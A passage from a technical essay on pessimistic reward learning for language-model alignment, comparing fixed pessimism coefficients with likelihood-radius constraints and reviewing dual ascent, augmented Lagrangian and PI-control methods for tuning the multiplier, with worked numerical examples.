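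If the offline code also averages, α = 1 is a very strong setting, but the design of the test may explain why it did no harm. The experiment used the answer key as the baseline policy, so pessimism pushed the model towards the correct answers, and VPO amounted to DPO plus ordinary supervised training on the solutions. Too much pessimism normally does harm because it holds the policy close to an imperfect baseline, but this baseline was perfect on the training questions.

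DPO's accuracy fell markedly after 1,000 training steps, whereas VPO's held up until training ended at 3,000. The pattern appeared in three models, so the added term seems to prevent the decline. But the paper gives no offline results for other values of α, and the experiment would be a poor basis for choosing α on a dataset where the preferred responses are merely better than the rejected ones.

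The online experiments do compare two coefficients. On the summarization task, VPO's win rate was less steady during training with α = 0.1 than with α = 0.01, but the larger value did better in direct comparisons with an online version of DPO. This is evidence about how much exploration is useful while new comparisons keep arriving. It doesn't carry over to pessimism on a fixed dataset, where a larger coefficient makes the policy more cautious instead of more exploratory.

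A second online experiment used about 61,000 comparisons, split into four portions. After three rounds, the model trained with VPO had a length-adjusted AlpacaEval score of 22.15%, and the one trained with DPO had 22.19%. The paper does not give α for this experiment. Mei and colleagues leave rules for choosing α without prior information to future work.

### A weight taken from DPO

In PET, their adversarial method for fine-tuning a reward model, Xu and colleagues give the loss a weight of 10. They express it as a "pessimistic coefficient" of 1/10 and cite the setup of the original DPO paper. DPO has no pessimistic coefficient because it has no adversarial reward. Its closest parameter is the KL coefficient, so Xu and colleagues probably reused that value for the 1/10.

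If PET's loss is an average, a weight of 10 means η = 0.1 and λ = 10/N. This η would be 20 times RPO's under the first reading of RPO's weight, and a fifth of the η in RPO's beta series under the second. In the earlier example with 10,000 comparisons, the formula shared by the two theorems gave η = 0.035 for rewards with a range of 1 and η = 0.000022 for a range of 5. PET's η would be about three times the first value and 4,500 times the second.

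PET's coefficient may not have determined the amount of pessimism. PET made one pass over the data with a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁸, a hundredth of the rate for the policy. Fine-tuning starts from a reward model that already fits the comparisons, where the gradient of the loss is close to zero, so at first almost the whole step comes from the value term, whatever its weight. If training stopped well before the two terms balanced, the learning rate and the number of steps limited the pessimism, and a weight of 5 or 20 might have produced nearly the same reward.

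Xu and colleagues vary the number of sampled responses, both when fine-tuning the reward and when using it, but they do not vary the weight.

| Responses sampled | Win rate with PET's reward | Win rate with the ordinary reward |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 38.2% | 28.4% |
| 32 | 36.6% | 32.0% |
| 64 | 39.2% | 32.0% |
| 128 | 36.8% | 34.2% |

This is an indirect test of pessimism. Choosing the best of more responses moves the policy further from the baseline, which raises its standard error and, at a fixed coefficient, the effective radius. PET's win rate shows no trend, so the method tolerates at least this much variation. The ordinary reward improved as the number of samples grew, and PET's advantage shrank from 9.8 points to 2.6, so sampling had not yet started to exploit the ordinary reward's errors badly.

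The stronger evidence for PET is its 40.8% win rate in full policy training without a KL penalty. Adding a KL penalty with weight 0.05 lowered the win rate to 36.0% and reduced the policy's divergence from the reference from 114 to 11.6. Xu and colleagues conclude that the KL penalty excludes good policies. That may be right, but the win rate could also have fallen because PET's reward was too pessimistic to combine with a second safeguard. In that case, a larger weight on the loss would restore the win rate even with the KL penalty.

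Random variation between runs also makes results from a single setting less informative. On the film-review task, PET scored 98.3 in the main comparison, above DPO's 95.0. The appendix reports a mean of 96.1 over two seeds, so the second run must have scored about 93.9, below DPO. On summarization the two runs were closer, at 40.8% and about 42.0%. In direct comparisons of summaries, PET's policy beat the KL-penalized policy 57.2% of the time and was level with DPO at 50.1%.

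Xu and colleagues come closest to reporting a radius. They state that the pessimistic reward's prediction loss is as low as the ordinary reward's, and argue that PET therefore finds the most pessimistic reward among those that fit well. But they give no figures, and "as low" is too imprecise to establish a radius. If two average losses agree to within 0.005, the totals over 10,000 comparisons can still differ by 50. A reward with that much excess loss is far outside a radius of 2, and also outside the chi-square radius of 9.15 for ten weights.

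### A radius that the experiment leaves out

Ahmed and colleagues assume that each response's true reward lies within a margin κ(a) of its estimate r̂(a), so the worst case is r̂(a) − κ(a). With a KL penalty of coefficient β, the robust policy is the ordinary DPO policy with each response's probability multiplied by exp(−κ(a)/β) and then rescaled so the probabilities sum to one. An engineer can therefore try several levels of pessimism on a finished model without retraining it.

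The margin κ comes from a graph in which the responses to a prompt are points and the comparisons are links between them. A response with few links, or with links only to other rarely compared responses, has a large margin. In the simplest case, with two responses and n comparisons between them, the formula reduces to

κ = √ρ/(2√n), where ρ = C(2 + ln(1/δ))/γ².

Here δ is the permitted failure probability, C is an unspecified constant, and γ is the smallest slope of σ over the score differences the class allows. If scores lie between −1 and 1, then γ = 0.105. With C = 1 and δ = 0.05, √ρ is 21.3, and 100 comparisons give κ = 1.06. The margin of error on each score then exceeds the maximum score of 1, so even a response estimated at 1 could have a true score below 0. The margin falls to 0.1 only after about 11,000 comparisons of the same two responses.

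The theorem also requires that comparisons connect all the responses to a prompt. A language model can produce an enormous number of responses to each prompt, but a typical preference dataset compares only two of them, so the formula gives no margin for the rest.

This may be why the language-model test instead uses an "ambiguity score", which Ahmed and colleagues compute from how strongly the model favors one response in a pair over the other. They multiply probabilities by exp(−ρ × score), where ρ is a weight rather than the theoretical radius, and test ρ = 1 and ρ = 3. On a model with half a billion parameters, the accuracy at picking the preferred response was 0.58 both without the change and with either weight. The average gap in log-probability between preferred and rejected responses rose from 21.97 to 22.20 with ρ = 1 and 23.05 with ρ = 3.

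The unchanged accuracy is expected if the score depends only on the prompt, as the description suggests, because every response to the prompt then has its probability multiplied by the same factor, which rescaling cancels. The larger gap would come from giving ambiguous prompts less weight in the average rather than from a different policy. The paper's other experiment, in a small grid world with unevenly distributed comparisons, is more informative about pessimism. The robust policy earned 0.609 against DPO's 0.570 and violated 73% fewer constraints. But the paper does not give the constant C behind these results, so another engineer could not reproduce the radius.

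### The number that is missing

The RPO and VPO papers could have reported the effective radius with almost no extra work. Both also train a DPO model on the same comparisons, and its final loss can stand in for L(r̂) in the calculation described earlier. For example, if the average DPO loss on 60,000 comparisons were 0.602 for the pessimistic model and 0.600 for the DPO model, the effective radius would be 120. In RPO's case, the two training runs are also the same length, which removes most of the distortion from incomplete training.

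The matching value, the relative value of the policy minus its KL penalty, is just as easy to obtain. By the formula above, it equals β times the fall in the average log-probability of the preferred responses since the start of training. With β = 0.01, a fall of 100 corresponds to a value of 1. Liu and colleagues plot this log-probability during training, so their plots give one coordinate of a point on the trade-off curve but not the other, the excess loss.

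None of these papers compares a hard radius with a fixed coefficient on the same language-model task. That comparison would take a lot of compute at full scale, but one of Mei and colleagues' simulations would be a suitable small test. It has a single prompt with ten possible responses, whose true rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1. Averaged over 50 runs, VPO came closer to the best policy than maximum likelihood did at every dataset size shown. With ten scores and a convex loss, a standard solver can also find the worst-case reward within any radius. Running both versions over a range of radii and coefficients would show how much performance a fixed coefficient loses when coverage varies from run to run. The true rewards are known, so the comparison wouldn't need a judge model.

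## Coefficients that adjust themselves to a target radius

An engineer who wants a particular radius ζ can have the training loop adjust the coefficient λ, raising it when the reward's excess loss is above ζ and lowering it when the excess loss is below. If the reward class is convex, this finds the matching coefficient. If no coefficient matches the radius, the loop alternates between rewards with excess losses above and below ζ. Penalizing only the excess loss beyond ζ avoids this but requires measuring the excess loss accurately.

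### Dual ascent

The Lagrangian of the hard problem, G + λ(e − ζ), changes with λ at the rate e − ζ. Maximizing it over λ by gradient steps gives the rule known as dual ascent,

λ ← max(0, λ + h(e − ζ)),

where h is a step size.

In the example with 70 wins in 100 comparisons, a radius of 2 matches λ = 0.104. Suppose λ starts at 0.2, h is 0.02, and the reward search runs to completion before each update. The coefficient falls to 0.171, 0.147 and 0.127 in the first three updates and reaches 0.104 after seven. With h = 0.1 it never settles, and within six updates it ranges from 0.05 to 0.62. In the quadratic approximation, h has to be below λ*/ζ for the updates to settle. That limit is about 0.05 here, but it can't be calculated in advance because it depends on λ*, the multiplier that the method is used to find.

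A multiplicative update, λ ← λ(e/ζ)^q, avoids this dependence. In the same approximation, it converges for any q between 0 and 1. Setting q = 1/2 gives the square-root correction described earlier, which takes λ from 0.2 to 0.106 in a single update.

The starting value of the multiplier λ needs more care in pessimistic reward learning than in most constrained training. It is safer to start with a large λ, which keeps the reward close to r̂. Ramirez and colleagues recommend starting multipliers at zero to avoid presuming a trade-off, but here λ = 0 removes the comparisons from the objective, and the search can ruin the reward model before λ has grown.

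A run that starts at the baseline policy has a related problem. The search returns r̂ there, so the excess loss is 0 and λ falls at every update, even if its initial value was suitable. By the time the policy moves away from the baseline, λ may be far too small. A lower limit on λ, or a delay before its first update, prevents this.

### A loop with three players

PET, the method of Xu and colleagues, alternates between a policy and a reward model with a fixed coefficient. Adding the multiplier as a third player gives this loop:

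```
fit r̂ to the comparisons; store its loss on each one, and the total L(r̂)
r ← r̂;  π ← reference policy;  λ ← a large starting value
repeat:
    reward:      take several gradient steps on r to lower G(π, r) + λ L(r)
    policy:      take a few steps on π to raise G(π, r) − β KL(π, reference)
    multiplier:  every K rounds,
                     e ← L(r) − L(r̂), summed over all comparisons
                     λ ← max(λ_min, λ + h (e − ζ))
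```

If e is negative, r fits the comparisons better than r̂ does, and the code should replace the stored losses with those of r.

The problem maximizes the Lagrangian over the policy and the multiplier λ and minimizes it over the reward. Without the KL term, the Lagrangian is jointly linear in the policy's probabilities and λ, and the KL term only makes it more concave. If the reward class is convex, the multiplier therefore only adds one coordinate to the maximization, and the usual saddle-point theory still applies.

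The multiplier step needs the excess loss over the whole dataset, because an estimate from a batch of 64 is too noisy. For 10,000 comparisons, its standard error is about 25, as calculated earlier, if the code subtracts r̂'s stored loss on the same 64 comparisons. If the code instead subtracts r̂'s average loss over the whole dataset, and people's choices split 70 to 30 throughout, the standard error is about 485.

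Small steps average this noise out, but slowly. In the earlier example about detail, λ* is 0.4 at the end of the run. Keeping the random variation in λ to about 10% of that value requires h ≈ 0.00005. The multiplier then takes about 2,000 updates to close most of any gap between λ and λ*, which uses as many comparisons as twelve passes over the dataset. A few exact measurements of the loss would take less compute, because they need no gradients. Measuring the loss on the full dataset once every 1,000 reward steps adds roughly 5% to the compute needed to train the reward.

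Most published adversarial methods have only two players. *Model-based Offline RL via Robust Value-Aware Model Learning* (2026) notes that when the adversary is a learned model of the environment, researchers usually treat λ as a Lagrange multiplier but tune it by hand and fix it for each task. *Policy-Driven World Model Adaptation for Robust Offline Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) comes closer to the loop above by treating the adversary's search as a constrained problem and including the adversary's expected response in the policy's update.

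*Adversarial Policy Optimization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) turns the hard problem of Zhan and colleagues into a game between policy and reward. It argues against using the plain excess loss as the penalty, because a game without the multiplier does not guarantee statistical efficiency. This is a fair objection to an arbitrary coefficient, but Liu and colleagues prove that a fixed coefficient scaled to the dataset can keep the 1/√N rate, though the bound then grows with C².

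### Bisection over separate runs

The alternative is to train with one coefficient, measure the result, and train again with another. Ramirez and colleagues did this in a digit-recognition experiment with a target of 50% of weights active. Their first two runs, at coefficients of 0.001 and 1, bracketed the target with 84.5% and 25.3% of weights active. Five more runs brought the share to within one percentage point of 50%. The seven runs took about 8.2 minutes each, or 57 minutes in total, while one run with an adjustable multiplier took 8.3 minutes. They cite an earlier study by Gallego-Posada and colleagues for the claim that a single run is enough.

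Another drawback of bisection over whole runs is that, in pessimistic training, the coefficient it finds gives the right radius only at the end of a run. In the detail example, the coefficient that matches the target radius rises from 0.05 to 0.4 as the policy changes. Dual ascent can follow this rise if the multiplier adjusts faster than the policy. However, bisection keeps each run simple, because the coefficient is constant and there is no feedback that could oscillate. It also takes little compute when the policy is frozen, because each trial then retrains only the reward.

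*Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (Latham and Moharrami, 2026) analyzes both methods for a problem in which a formula gives the best policy for any multiplier, so testing a multiplier requires no training run. The error bound for bisection halves with each step, while the bound for dual ascent shrinks only in proportion to one over the number of steps. Bisection also needs no step size, but it relies on the correct sign of the violation. One wrong sign discards the half of the interval that contains the answer, whereas dual ascent can recover from a bad measurement. With a standard error of 25 around a radius of 2, a single batch would give the wrong sign almost half the time.

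### When no coefficient matches

The class with three rewards shows what dual ascent does when no coefficient matches the radius. Near, Middle and Far have excess losses of 0, 1.5 and 3 and relative values of 1.0, 0.8 and 0. The radius is 2, so the hard limit selects Middle. λ starts at 0.5, with h = 0.05.

| Update | λ | Selected reward | e − ζ | Next λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | Near | −2 | 0.40 |
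| 2 | 0.40 | Near | −2 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 0.30 | Far | +1 | 0.35 |
| 4 | 0.35 | Near | −2 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.25 | Far | +1 | 0.30 |
| 6 | 0.30 | Far | +1 | 0.35 |

Updates 4 to 6 then repeat forever. The coefficient oscillates around 1/3, and the loop selects Near a third of the time and Far two thirds. It never selects Middle. A smaller h narrows the swings but leaves these proportions unchanged.

The average relative value is 1/3, which is the worst case against an adversary that may choose at random, but the hard worst case is 0.8. The method would still appear to work in a log of averages, because the average excess loss is exactly 2.

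When training stops, the engineer has either Near, which has no pessimism, or Far, which breaks the limit. Averaging the two networks' weights does not solve this. *Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization* (Wolf, Fatkhullin and He, 2026) points out, for policies, that averaging network parameters generally does not give a meaningful average of what the networks do. The engineer could keep both reward models and average their scores, but the resulting reward function usually lies outside the original class.

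### Penalizing only the violation

A different penalty solves the problem in this example. Instead of λe, the search pays

μ × max(0, e − ζ),

which is zero anywhere inside the radius. Near and Middle keep their values of 1.0 and 0.8, and Far's total is 0 + μ × 1. Middle therefore has the lowest total for every μ above 0.8. The ordinary penalty failed because it also charged Middle for its permitted excess loss of 1.5.

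In general, μ must exceed the steepest downward slope from the point (ζ, v(ζ)) to any reward outside the radius. In a convex class that slope is at most λ*, so any μ above λ* works. For the network with one hidden unit at radius 2, the threshold is (0.42 + 5)/(8.23 − 2) ≈ 0.87. The threshold can be much higher if a very pessimistic reward lies just beyond the radius. If Far's excess loss were 2.01, μ would have to be above 80.

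Unlike a fixed λ, one value of μ can work for many policies. Policies A and B, with standard errors of 0.1 and 0.8, had matching coefficients of 0.05 and 0.4. With μ = 1, both get an effective radius of exactly 2, and A ranks above B, as it does under the hard limit. Ramirez and colleagues exempt penalties of this kind from their criticism of fixed coefficients.

The drawback of this penalty is its kink at the boundary. In the example with 70 wins, the loss at radius 2 rises by 9.61 per unit decrease in the lead. With μ = 1, a gradient step from just inside the boundary lowers the lead by the learning rate, and a step from just outside raises it by 8.6 times the learning rate. The lead therefore zigzags, and the penalty is active in about one step out of 9.61. The average weight on the loss is 1/9.61 = 0.104, which equals the multiplier. The zigzag is harmless when the learning rate is small,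 but it grows with μ.

Batch noise is a more serious obstacle. Suppose the code uses one batch of 64 to decide whether the reward violates the limit and another to compute the gradient. With 10,000 comparisons and a radius of 2, the penalty is on about 45% of the time when the true excess loss is 0.5 and 55% of the time when it is 8. The average weight stays close to μ/2, so the method acts like a fixed coefficient. Wolf and colleagues explain that a nonlinear penalty generally needs separate estimates of the constraint's value and its gradient, and that the mismatch biases the update. Measuring the excess loss on the full dataset avoids this, as it does for dual ascent.

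Squaring the violation removes the kink. Wolf and colleagues use a squared penalty to train agents that explore widely within limits, and prove that the last policy is close to optimal and nearly satisfies the constraint. However, the result slightly overshoots the limit because a squared penalty has no slope at the boundary. With the penalty ½(e − ζ)², the example with 70 wins ends at an excess loss of 2.10 instead of 2.

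### Augmented Lagrangians and damped updates

The augmented Lagrangian method combines a multiplier with a squared penalty. The reward search minimizes

G + (max(0, λ + c(e − ζ))² − λ²)/(2c),

where c sets the strength of the squared part. At any reward, the effective weight on the loss is max(0, λ + c(e − ζ)), which rises as soon as the excess loss does. After each search, λ takes the value of this weight. The multiplier gradually supplies the force that the squared penalty lacks at the boundary, so the overshoot disappears without an enormous c.

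On the three-reward class with λ = 0, the totals are 1.0 for Near, 0.8 for Middle and c/2 for Far. If c is above 1.6, the search selects Middle. Its excess loss is below 2, so λ stays at 0 and the method has converged. If c is 1, the loop repeats the sequence Far, Middle, Middle, which is better than plain dual ascent but still unstable.

Another approach keeps the ordinary Lagrangian and changes how the multiplier moves. Engineers call it PI control, for "proportional-integral":

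λ ← max(0, λ + h(eₜ − ζ) + ω(eₜ − eₜ₋₁)).

The last term, the one with ω, lowers λ while the excess loss is still falling, before the reward overshoots. Sohrabi, Ramirez and colleagues (2024) explain in *On PI Controllers for Updating Lagrange Multipliers in Constrained Optimization* that plain dual ascent accumulates past violations, so after a long violation λ is too large and pushes the reward well inside the limit. They tested several methods on a support vector machine, a classical classifier with one constraint per data point. They tuned each method to get as close as possible to the correct multipliers within 5,000 steps, and only their version of PI control reached them. Standard momentum methods kept oscillating.

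*Dual Optimistic Ascent (PI Control) is the Augmented Lagrangian Method in Disguise* (Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien, 2025) proves that, with ω = c, the two approaches follow the same path when the constraint is an equality. When it is an inequality, as here, they have the same stable solutions under standard regularity conditions. In the example with 70 wins, the penalized objective has a curvature of about 2.5 at the solution, and the brake adds 9.61² × ω. With ω = 0.1 the total is nearly 12, so disturbances die out much faster.

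Too large an ω also causes problems. At ω = 10 the curvature is over 900, so the reward's learning rate has to be below about 0.002. The added curvature applies only to changes that affect the total loss, so at that rate every other part of the reward model learns very slowly. Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien note that nobody can know the right value in advance, and suggest borrowing the schedules that engineers already use to raise c during training.

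The equivalence also fails when the model takes several gradient steps between multiplier updates, as the reward does in the loop above. From the second step on, the multiplier stays fixed and the search minimizes the ordinary Lagrangian. In the three-reward class, a search run to completion under PI control never selects Middle, because no value of λ makes Middle's total the lowest. PI control with single steps can reach points in a dent of a smooth curve, and Ramirez and colleagues used it to solve the cosine-sine example at every limit they tried. For a reward model that trains for many steps at a time, the explicit augmented Lagrangian is the better choice.

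Noise also affects PI control, because the brake uses the difference between two measurements. If each measurement has a standard error of 25, their difference has a standard error of about 35. Sohrabi and colleagues smooth this term with a moving average. They also warn against "dual restarts", which reset a multiplier to zero as soon as its constraint appears to hold. With batches of 64, a reward with a true excess loss of 20 would appear to satisfy a radius of 2 about 40% of the time. Each reset would remove the comparisons from the objective.

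### Evidence from other constrained problems

Ramirez and colleagues tested how much tuning dual ascent needs. In the classification task described earlier, none of their 20 fixed coefficients reached the 70% target. They then used the same 20 numbers as step sizes for the multiplier, and the 15 from 0.00215 to 100 reached it. Of the other five, one was zero, which leaves the multiplier unchanged, and four raised it too slowly to reach the target within the 10,000 training steps. At the target, accuracy was 84%, compared with 74% for the fixed coefficient that came closest.

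The successful runs ended with a multiplier of about 1.83, which lies between two of the fixed coefficients, 1 and 2.15. Since plain dual ascent was stable there, a fixed coefficient of 1.83 would probably have worked too. So the experiment is good evidence that a step size is easier to choose than a coefficient, but it isn't good evidence that penalties cannot reach the solution. It also used only 400 data points and computed the constraint on all of them at every step, so it had none of the noise that makes a likelihood limit difficult.

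In *Optimal Conservative Offline RL with General Function Approximation via Augmented Lagrangian*, Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2022) theoretically analyze a method for reinforcement learning on logged data. The method learns a weight for each logged action, and the weighted frequencies must form a valid probability distribution. Without an added penalty, the shortfall from the best policy may never shrink, even when the task is a single choice among a few options.

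Penalizing distance from the logged behavior restores the 1/√N rate in that simplest case. When the best choice depends on context, some problems have a slower rate whatever the penalty's weight. The weight has to be small to limit bias, but a small weight does not enforce validity in the contexts that matter. An augmented Lagrangian penalizes only invalidity and keeps the 1/√N rate. This supports separating the constraint from the coefficient, but validity is a different constraint from likelihood, so the theorem does not carry over to reward learning.

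### Multipliers in language-model alignment

Several recent methods train language models with adjustable multipliers. They are evidence only by analogy, because most limit how unsafe the policy's responses can be, and none limits how much likelihood an adversarial reward may lose.

Li, Ju and Shroff (2026), in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual*, show how easily the usual updates fail. Their smallest example has one prompt and two responses, and the policy may give the higher-scoring response at most 30% of the time. With step sizes of 0.6, plain updates of the policy and the multiplier never converge, but damping both makes them converge. The paper also proves that the final policy converges, which matters because developers deploy the final model and standard guarantees cover only an average over training.

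They then trained a seven-billion-parameter model on about 27,000 prompts. The damped method scored higher than the plain one on helpfulness and safety. However, they deliberately chose step sizes that would make the plain method unstable, and they scored both methods with the same kind of learned reward and cost models used in training. The experiment shows that damping helps when step sizes are too large, but it did not test how much damping helps after careful tuning.

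Latham and Moharrami maximize a safety score while requiring a minimum helpfulness score. They used about 74,000 comparisons and let the policy choose between two given responses to each prompt. Over 1,000 multiplier updates, the average shortfall in helpfulness fell from 0.2394 to 0.0006. The theoretical step size was so small that they multiplied it by 100 to 10,000, depending on the distance from the target, and their theorem does not cover this adjustment.

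In *Provably Efficient Direct Primal-Dual Optimization for Constrained Preference Learning*, Wei, Guo and colleagues (2025) adapt DPO to the same kind of problem without training a separate cost model. They criticize an earlier method that assumes the right multiplier is known, because its error bound depends on the distance between its multiplier and the optimal one, and that distance can be unbounded. Fixed coefficients in pessimistic reward learning have the same weakness.

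Two methods limit the training loss separately for each example. *Feasible Learning* (2025) requires the DPO model to give every preferred response a win probability of at least exp(−ε). If two people disagree about the same pair, both limits can hold only when ε is at least ln 2 ≈ 0.69, and at that value the two responses must score equally. *Every Sample Counts* (2026) fine-tunes language models with an augmented Lagrangian and one multiplier per example. These methods suggest that a single multiplier for the total loss would be practical, but neither includes an adversary that pushes the loss toward its limit.

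### Is the extra machinery worth it?

Critics can reasonably object that the three-player loop replaces one setting with several: the radius, the step size, the damping, the interval between measurements and the lower limit on λ. Ramirez and colleagues acknowledge that such loops may oscillate or diverge, and that damping adds settings that need tuning for each new problem. They answer that a bad step size only leads to a poor solution of the right problem, while a bad coefficient changes which problem is solved. This is correct for a convex class, but in a class like the three-reward example, plain dual ascent solves the randomized problem even when well tuned.

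The radius is harder to justify because no statistical rule gives a trustworthy ζ for a large network. An engineer has to tune it much as they would tune λ. Ramirez and colleagues concede that a penalty may be more natural when a quantity has no clear threshold, and the excess loss of a large reward model seems to be such a quantity.

However, even an arbitrary radius, unlike a fixed λ, allows the same loss of log-likelihood when the policy, the dataset or the scale of the rewards changes. This matters most to someone reusing a setting in a long run or on a new dataset. For a short run whose policy stays close to the data, a fixed λ and one measurement of the excess loss at the end may be enough.

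Neither method protects against memorization. A large network can satisfy a limit on the training comparisons by memorizing individual choices, while the adversary pushes its scores for other responses as low as it can.
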